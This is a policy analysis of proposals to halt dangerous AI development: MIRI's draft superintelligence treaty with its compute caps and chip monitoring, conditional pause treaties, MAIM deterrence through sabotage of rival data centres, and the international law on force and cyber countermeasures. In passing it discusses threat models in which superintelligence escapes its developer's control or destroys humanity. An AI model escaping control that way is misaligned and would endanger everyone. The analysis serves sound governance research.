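Governments could next agree on those steps at two meetings. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the General Assembly plans an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December to build support before a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Neither meeting is likely to create an inspectorate. But governments were able to adopt a convention on reporting nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, partly because IAEA experts had written guidelines on the subject the year before.

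## A draft treaty to halt the most dangerous development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed draft treaty available for a red line on AI development. Its 15 articles contain a full set of rules for inspectors to enforce, which people who propose an AI agency usually say little about. Its four drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. They admit that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such a treaty, and they call the numbers in it best guesses.

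### What the draft bans and what it monitors

Article I forbids members to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, or to let anyone in their territory do so. The draft defines this as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training that breaks the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. An accuser then has to prove how much compute a developer used, but not what the developer intended.

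The limits on training a new model are as follows:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must first show inspectors their code and data, use only approved methods, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

A lower cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to *post-training*, the further training of a finished model. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall downloaded copies, so the cap is meant to stop people from greatly improving them. The treaty's technical staff could grant exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

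Running existing models would stay legal. The drafters accepted this because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to help much with building superintelligence. They warn that once a model is dangerous just to run, governments must control its use as well as its training, which is much more intrusive. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capabilities, so this part of the draft probably needs revising.

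The draft treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Members would have 120 days to register and move the chips, although the drafters' timetable allows two years to find all clusters of fewer than 100 chips. If inspectors could not verify what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

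### Five years on sixteen chips

The chip limit makes it slow to reach the training cap in secret. The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them at 40 per cent utilisation perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

Dividing 10²⁴ by this gives about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years. The drafters get two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed.

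The same cluster would reach the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in six months, or in 73 days under the drafters' assumptions. Someone with half a million dollars could make a forbidden improvement to a downloaded model with too few chips to require registration. The post-training cap looks like the weakest of the limits. A hundred such clusters working together could reach the main cap in 18 days. The draft treats chips networked in this way as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but not necessarily easy to detect.

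Most well-known recent models are above the cap. The table uses the drafters' estimates for the two DeepSeek models and gpt-oss-120B, and the figures given earlier for the others.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of the cap | Time on 16 chips at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 | 15 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 | 20 years |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 | 25 years |
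| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 | 100 years |
| Largest Llama 3 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 38 | 190 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 | 2,500 years |

The treaty would ban anyone from repeating the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The EU still allows training above that level.

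Some campaigners want a lower cap. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of MIRI's cap. The MIRI drafters chose a level slightly below the strong models of 2025 because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. They point out that countries have accepted limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers scrapped dozens of warships.

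### Which research would become illegal

Better training methods would soon undermine a fixed cap. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, in two years the 16 chips could do in about seven months what takes them five years now. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over scattered sites, more powerful or efficient AI chips, and ways to manufacture those chips.

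An international office would classify each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Work on controlled topics could continue under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

The drafters worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. That equals roughly two years of normal progress. Another such invention might give inspectors little warning.

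To enforce the research limits, governments would interview AI researchers, track where they work, and put auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. However, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and around a million work for the most relevant chip companies. The drafters concede that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers could be hard to find.

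The main legal precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but then dropped the case.

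AI methods are also much more widely known than bomb designs and have many more ordinary uses. A faster way to train a protein model may work equally well for a language model, so the boundary between permitted and forbidden research would often be unclear.

### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could add others. A technical body under the Council would handle the daily work. In an emergency, its head could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

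The Council would decide by consensus, so the two governments could act without persuading a hundred others. But a challenge inspection would need the Council's approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own secret sites. The chemical weapons treaty gives no single country such a veto. If both countries approved an inspection, the inspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

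The draft also requires consensus to find that a member broke the agreement. To monitor the two countries most able to build superintelligence, it therefore depends on permanent inspectors at declared sites and on each country's spies to look for undeclared ones.

Members other than the United States and China could recommend amendments, but any amendment would bind every member once those two countries agreed to it. Under the usual rule of treaty law, an amendment binds only the countries that accept it.

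Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly join a treaty led by China. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### From a written question to military force

A member that suspects another of a breach would first ask it for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Council could investigate. If it found a breach, it could order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions" under Article XII. These include cyberattacks to sabotage a project, seizure of chips, and military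 strikes on AI hardware.

Except in an emergency, members would have to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. They would also need credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Any use of force would have to be necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop when the threat ends. The attacker would have to explain its action publicly and could not use it to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

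These conditions are sensible, but a single member could decide for itself that it had met them. The Council would review the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and a training run does not easily fit that description. Members might consent in advance to action on their own territory, but they cannot consent for countries that have not joined, and lawyers disagree about how far even members' consent can go.

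### A pause that waits for a failed test

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that is milder than MIRI's draft. Training above a compute threshold would stay legal, but auditors would examine the model, its protection against theft, and how the company manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The United Kingdom, Japan and several other countries already have such institutes, so governments could start much sooner than with MIRI's draft.

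It is hard to decide which test results should trigger a pause. The UK's institute has said that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Anthropic found that passing a biology test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either.

Scholefield and colleagues discuss the work of Luca Righetti, a researcher who would prefer tests that leave little room for argument, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Anthropic's laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, which shows how difficult it is to get a clear answer. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe, which might amount to a ban given today's methods.

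The risk also depends on how many developers a failed test would stop. Suppose tests catch nine in ten dangerous models, and developers submit ten dangerous models one after another. If a failure stops only that model, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If the first failure pauses all development above the threshold, the chance falls to 10 per cent, because a dangerous model gets through only if the tests miss the first one. The wider pause is much safer, but a single false alarm would also trigger it.

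MIRI argues against waiting for evidence, because governments may recognise a dangerous model only after someone has built it, and because every year of delay leaves more chips to track. An essay in Persuasion also argues for acting now, because within a few years the equipment needed for superintelligence could be too small to monitor.

A conditional treaty also shares a weakness with the company pledges, since members would have to stop just when stopping was hardest. But members would give up little until there was evidence of danger, and a failed test might persuade governments even if no theoretical argument could. Registering chips now would prepare for either treaty. Wagman's warning signs could be additional triggers for the conditional treaty.

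### Is the harm large enough to justify the halt?

The drafters argue for broad limits because the potential harm is so large. They say many experts see around a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that governments take strict precautions against far less likely disasters. The estimate is contested. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most gave a lower one.

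A rough calculation shows how much depends on these estimates. Suppose a halt lasts 20 years and delays medical advances that would have prevented 3 million of the world's 60 million or so deaths each year. The delay would lead to 60 million additional deaths. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

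That favours the halt unless the danger is very small or the treaty would do little to reduce it. The case would be stronger if it counted future generations and the exemptions for medical AI, and weaker if it counted the wars or repression that enforcement might cause.

Critics who accept the treaty's aim can still object to a ban. A ban fails the European courts' necessity test if a milder measure would work as well, and the conditional treaty is an obvious candidate. The drafters can reply that current tests of AI systems are too unreliable for a conditional treaty. That is a good answer for now, but it would be weaker if the tests improved.

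The research limits are the hardest part to defend, because they would restrict what people can teach and publish even if those people have no dangerous system. The ban on more efficient chips would also keep electricity costs high for uses of AI that the treaty allows.

The drafters acknowledge that a government could abuse its power to monitor training and track researchers. They answer that without a halt, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. But that argument compares the treaty with an almost unregulated race. A conditional treaty might prevent such concentrated control with less surveillance, provided its tests worked. Narrow legal powers and public reporting could limit abuse in democracies, but they would protect researchers much less in countries without independent courts.

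### What might persuade Washington and Beijing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the common assumption that a halt is against a country's own interest. A simple version with invented numbers shows how this could be so. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, a reliable halt at 40, and a catastrophe at −1,000. It has a 60 per cent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, and c is the chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worth

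60(1 − c) − 1,000c.

This is below 40 once c exceeds about 2 per cent, so the government should then prefer a halt. If it values a catastrophe at only −100, the threshold rises to 12.5 per cent. A government with a 40 per cent chance of winning should prefer the halt if there is any risk of catastrophe. The country that thinks it is ahead is therefore harder to persuade, and its decision depends heavily on how seriously its leaders take the danger.

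Experts disagree about how dangerous the AI race itself is. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between rivals more stable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating and argues for cooperation.

In a poll that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Opponents of a halt doubt that China would stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after public figures called for a ban in October 2025.

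Scher and Thiergart suggested that the United States might manage without an agreement for a while if export controls and strong security kept frontier development inside the country. But MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

The drafters expect the two governments to approach a treaty in stages. The governments would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and by tracking their chips. Next they would open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only in the third stage. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but the two governments have not yet made the first-stage promise about cyberattacks.

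### Countries that stay out or leave

The drafters estimate that even if both the United States and China halted development, a developer elsewhere would catch up in only a couple of years. Members would therefore press other countries to join. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members. They would also need permission to sell non-members any other processor made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the main chips in modern phones and many in cars.

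A country that stayed out could therefore lose much more than AI, while most countries would give up little by joining because they have no frontier developer. The proposal is milder in one respect, since people in non-member countries could still rent monitored computing power in member countries. Members could withdraw that access too if they needed to apply more pressure.

MIRI argues that a halt could work without every country if a coalition controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. This seems right if the missing countries are small. The halt would not work if either the United States or China stayed out, because each already has large data centres and its own chip designers.

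A member could leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines, and afterwards the other members could still take protective actions against it. But a government that left to build a forbidden model would not want to cooperate. If it seized a monitored site with 100,000 H100s, it could match the training compute of Grok 4 in about five months, so the other members would have about that long to respond.

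The drafters mention stronger safeguards. The United States and China could install off switches in each other's clusters, though few governments would want a rival to be able to switch off computers that their hospitals rely on. Members could also keep their chips in third countries that could confiscate them. Destroying all AI chips might delay a violator by a decade or more, but it would also end the permitted uses.

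### Could middle powers start without them?

Some advocates of a halt would start with a coalition of middle powers to deter everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The term "middle power" has no settled definition, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, but here it means countries such as Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands, with advanced economies but little chance of winning the AI race. Supporters say the alternative is to side with a superpower and hope it keeps control of its AI and then respects its allies' independence.

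Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory would give such a coalition some leverage. With Taiwan's help, it could cut off the supply of new advanced chips. But American and Chinese data centres would keep running, so this would slow the race without stopping it. Washington could also threaten or reward members one at a time until some of them left. The coalition could set heavy penalties for leaving, but a government that depends on American troops may fear losing those troops more than it fears the penalties.

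Forethought, a research group, recommends that middle powers keep their economic and military leverage instead. They would secure access to frontier AI and build factories, robots and semiconductors, and those with nuclear weapons would keep the ability to retaliate after an attack. Later they would use this leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. Forethought does not advise them to build frontier models, because catching up with the United States would be very hard.

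This plan suits a government whose main fear is domination by a superpower. It offers little protection if the superpower loses control of its own system, so a government that worries more about that has better reason to join a coalition. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could put off the choice for a while, because both strategies depend on them keeping their place in the chip supply chain.

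## Sabotage and force as a deterrent

MIRI's draft would let treaty members attack a project that broke the rules. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival powers would be ready to do much the same without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" that supposedly stops nuclear powers from attacking each other.

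### A threat to strike first

According to the argument, which Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the first country with superintelligence could use it to build still more powerful systems, strengthen its cyber offence and defence, and eventually dominate the world. If the country instead lost control of the system, other countries would be in danger too. In either case, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes.

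The threat of sabotage or force can hold the leading country back only if a rival notices its AI project and recognises how dangerous it is. The rival must also be able to damage the project badly enough to matter, by means ranging from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to missile strikes. The leading country must believe that the rival would attack, and it must prefer restraint to carrying on under attack.

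MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, while a government under MAIM has to strike first, against a project that has not yet hurt anyone, because of what it expects the project to become.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend deterrence by sabotage against its critics. They say that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Because the urge to sabotage would exist anyway, they say governments should take steps to turn it into stable deterrence.

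This is both a prediction and a recommendation, and a reader can accept the prediction without the recommendation. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats them separately in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. His review draws on critics at the institute, RAND and MIRI, and on the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja.

### Recognising a decisive project

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption, that outsiders can detect some level of AI progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human systems. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

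AI progress is gradual, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event. Delaney points out that the United States could add computing power and lengthen its training runs little by little, so that no single step alarmed China. Using AI systems to automate AI research, and so speed up their own improvement, is an obvious red line, but that could also happen gradually. Influential people in China are also more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might monitor the wrong developments.

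Delaney counters that American laboratories probably can't keep their technical work secret from Chinese spies. He also expects the acceleration to take months or years, which would leave time to react. These points fairly address whether China would know what American models can do. But China would be attacking because of how it expects those models to affect the balance of power, which is much harder to predict.

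False alarms are a serious problem when the response is an attack. Suppose a rival's project has a 5 per cent chance of being decisive. If intelligence agencies recognise 80 per cent of decisive projects but raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the others, only about 30 per cent of their alarms will be correct.

### How long the damage would last

Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. MIRI's drafters think a Chinese company would need roughly that long to catch up if the United States made no further progress.

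If an attack destroys a share f of a country's leading computing power, and that power normally grows by a factor of g each year, the country needs

t = ln[1 / (1 − f)] / ln g

years to get back to where it was. At the 2.5-fold growth used earlier for leading clusters, an attacker would have to destroy 37 per cent of the computing power to cause a six-month delay. Destroying half would cause a delay of nine months, and destroying 90 per cent would cause one of about two and a half years. A rich government might rebuild faster, although Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* notes that transformers and cooling systems can take months to replace.

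The code, the researchers' knowledge and probably copies of the model would survive an attack, so the attacker might have to strike repeatedly. An attack can also make the target more determined. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq then built a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme.

The United States might also put its data centres underground or spread training over many sites. Delaney replies that AI computing is currently very centralised and that protecting it would take a lot of time and money. Merely claiming to have tampered with an American model might stop the armed forces from trusting it.

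*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. A laboratory that secures its models against theft could therefore leave a frightened rival with no option short of a missile attack.

### Attacking a nuclear power

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would subjugate them. But the governments that bombed nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran were attacking countries without nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in October 1964 but decided against it, even though China was still years from being able to hit an American city.

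Whether an attack makes sense depends on how bad defeat would be. In the racing example in the last section, a reliable halt was worth 40 to a government, losing the race 0 and a catastrophe −1,000. Suppose that an attack brings about a halt unless it leads to nuclear war, which has probability e. Attacking is then worth

40(1 − e) − 1,000e.

This is better than losing only if e is below about 4 per cent. But a government that expects to lose its independence along with the race might value defeat at −500, and would attack if it thought the chance of war was below 52 per cent. The leading country can't tell which kind of government it faces. China has also issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

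Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States backs down, and a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not. These are one researcher's guesses, but a government that wanted to rely on MAIM would need its own estimate of how likely that second outcome is.

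### Could retaliation be contained?

Defenders of MAIM expect an attacker to escalate gradually. Delaney writes that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, makes a similar case for American action if China takes the lead. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and considers missiles and bombs the most dangerous option.

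That seems right about a single cyberattack, since governments already tolerate many. They would be less likely to tolerate a campaign that held back an entire industry for six months, particularly if the same data centres served the armed forces. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own, and so invites miscalculation. The first claim is too sweeping, because an equilibrium's existence depends on how each side values the outcomes. But neither side knows how the other values them, so miscalculation remains a concern.

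Recent wars provide some evidence of the effects of strikes on data centres. Amazon said that drones hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, and that debris damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare* reports that the next morning, millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for a taxi or check their bank balance on their phones. The case shows that civilians would suffer from such a strike almost at once, but it provides little evidence of how a nuclear power would react to one in peacetime, because these countries were already caught up in a war.

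### Agreed red lines and inspections

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that governments could make deterrence safer by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building AI data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. The location also matters legally. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) argue in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians once a war begins.

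Delaney notes that a vague threat can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, yet it is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. But Russian pilots can turn back within minutes, and both sides have decades of practice. With AI, a government might not learn that it had crossed a rival's line until the rival attacked its data centres.

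With an agreed limit, both sides would judge whether a training run had exceeded a certain number of FLOP, which is simpler than guessing whether a project would lead to domination. Inspections would also reduce false alarms. If they raised the detection rate in the earlier example to 95 per cent and cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, 83 per cent of alarms would be correct, up from 30 per cent. Delaney thinks a standoff could last for years only with such verification, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out first.

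A much less attractive measure he lists for people who favour MAIM is for American laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch their work and disrupt it without missiles. Criminals and terrorists could use the same weaknesses to steal a dangerous model. Inspections would give a rival much of the same reassurance without leaving the models exposed.

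In 2023 the MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that countries should be willing to enforce an international moratorium by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike.

### When force is lawful

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, an October 2026 post on the blog Future of Citizenship, discusses how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. No treaty covers this directly, so the legality of such force depends mostly on the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, partly credit the Charter for the rarity of war between states today.

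MAIM may conflict with the ban on threats. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that publicly promised to bomb any data centre used to build superintelligence might therefore break the Charter even if it never attacked one. The court avoided ruling on nuclear deterrence as a policy, so the legality of deterrent threats is still open to some argument.

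One exception is force that the Security Council authorises because it thinks milder measures would be inadequate. The United States and China could each veto the use of force against themselves or anyone they chose to protect.

The other exception is self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act against an *imminent* attack. The usual test for imminence comes from an American diplomatic letter about the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. Under that test, the danger must be so immediate that it leaves no time for deliberation. Some governments now take a broader view and also consider how likely and serious the attack is, and whether this is the last chance to stop it.

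Training a powerful model is not an armed attack under any of these tests. A state would need strong evidence that its rival had decided to use the model in an armed attack and was about to do so. Fear of losing economic and military standing, which drives MAIM, isn't enough. Israel said it bombed Osirak to prevent a future nuclear attack, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

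An AI that escapes its developer is a different case, because there may be no hostile government. If the system were already causing deaths and destruction abroad, and the country hosting it could not or would not stop it, some states would claim a right to act inside that country. The United States and others used this "unwilling or unable" argument to justify striking Islamic State in Syria. Many states reject the argument, and it would not cover a system that had only shown it might escape.

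Grimal and Pollard (2022) argue that AI systems that help governments weigh their options could justify some attacks on threats that are not yet imminent, a position they call highly provocative. Better forecasts might show that an attack was coming, but they could not make developing a model count as an attack.

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. It isn't necessary if a cyber operation, a cut in chip supplies or negotiation would stop the attack in time. Proportionality depends on how much force it takes to end the danger, so destroying one site might be proportionate when a campaign against a country's power grid would not be.

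A state that claims self-defence must report it to the Security Council at once, but the requirement does little to restrain a powerful state. Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, concluded in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the American letter about that year's attack on Iran failed to identify a legal basis.

Once fighting begins, the law of war also applies to each strike. A data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must also not be excessive compared with that advantage. Russia and Ukraine have both attacked data centres, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications and the legal questions they raise. A laboratory training a forbidden model for medical research would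 be hard to describe as a military target, however dangerous the model was.

### Cyber operations below the level of force

A cyberattack can be a lawful countermeasure only if it does not count as a use of force. To decide whether it does, lawyers usually compare its scale and effects with those of a physical attack. The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in 2010, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, treated it as a use of force. An operation that physically destroyed AI chips would probably count as force too.

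A cyber operation that interrupted a training run without breaking anything probably would not count as a use of force, although France has said that even an operation with no physical effects might in some circumstances. Interrupting the run could still be unlawful. Many governments hold that interfering with computers in another country can violate its sovereignty, while the United Kingdom has denied that any such specific rule exists for cyber operations. This disagreement will matter more as AI comes to support key sectors and services, a shift that *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes as already under way.

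If the operation would otherwise be unlawful, it needs a legal justification. It can be justified as a countermeasure only if the target country has already breached an obligation, and no general rule of international law forbids a country to train a powerful model. Without an agreement, a rival could therefore not use this justification unless the project had violated some other obligation. A treaty with a development red line would make crossing that line a breach, which is a strong reason for governments worried about sabotage to prefer a binding text.

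Even after a breach, the operation would have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Pausing a forbidden training run for a week meets these conditions much better than permanently corrupting a model. An attacker would also need to know what else the site was running, because shutting down a hospital's records could break the rules that protect human rights. Keeping the operation secret would also be difficult, because the injured state should normally call on the other state to stop before acting. But the United Kingdom says it need not always give notice of a cyber countermeasure, because a warning could let the target defend itself.

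Good faith does not protect a state that acts on a mistaken conclusion that another has broken the treaty. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the state acts at its own risk, so it has good reason to wait for an inspectorate's finding if there is time.

A state facing grave danger could also plead *necessity*, which requires no earlier breach by the other state. It must show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and that it did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Necessity cannot excuse the use of force, but several governments accept that it can apply to cyber operations. The standard is strict. In the Danube dam case, Hungary argued that the project threatened its environment and drinking water, but the court found the danger too uncertain and distant. Predictions about superintelligence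 would face the same objection.

### Acting for an injured state

Few countries could disrupt a well-defended AI project alone, so an injured state may want help. If it has suffered an armed attack, its allies may help defend it at its request. The law on joint countermeasures is much less settled. When the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, it said that other countries in the region could take proportionate countermeasures for wrongs done to them, but that the United States could not do so on their behalf.

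Estonia argued in 2019 that states should be able to take countermeasures in support of a country hit by a cyberattack, partly because small countries often can't respond alone. France rejected the idea that year. Canada said in 2022 that it had not seen enough state practice to conclude that the law allows such countermeasures. New Zealand was open to them in limited circumstances.

The parties to an AI treaty may not need to settle this argument for a development red line, since a breach would probably injure all of them. If a breach harms only one country, such as an AI-driven intrusion into its hospitals, the others would have to rely on the disputed rule. They could still take lawful but unfriendly measures, such as stopping chip exports, and give the injured country intelligence or technical help. But if they knew that the operation they were helping was unlawful, they could share responsibility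 for it.

Several states acting at once can easily do too much. If five governments each interrupted a fifth of a violator's computing, each operation might look modest, but together they would shut down all of it. A treaty could require states to coordinate through one body, which would limit the total disruption and end the measures when inspectors confirmed the breach had stopped. The treaty could also give every party an express right to take non-forcible countermeasures, so that a small country asking for help would not have to rely on an unsettled rule.
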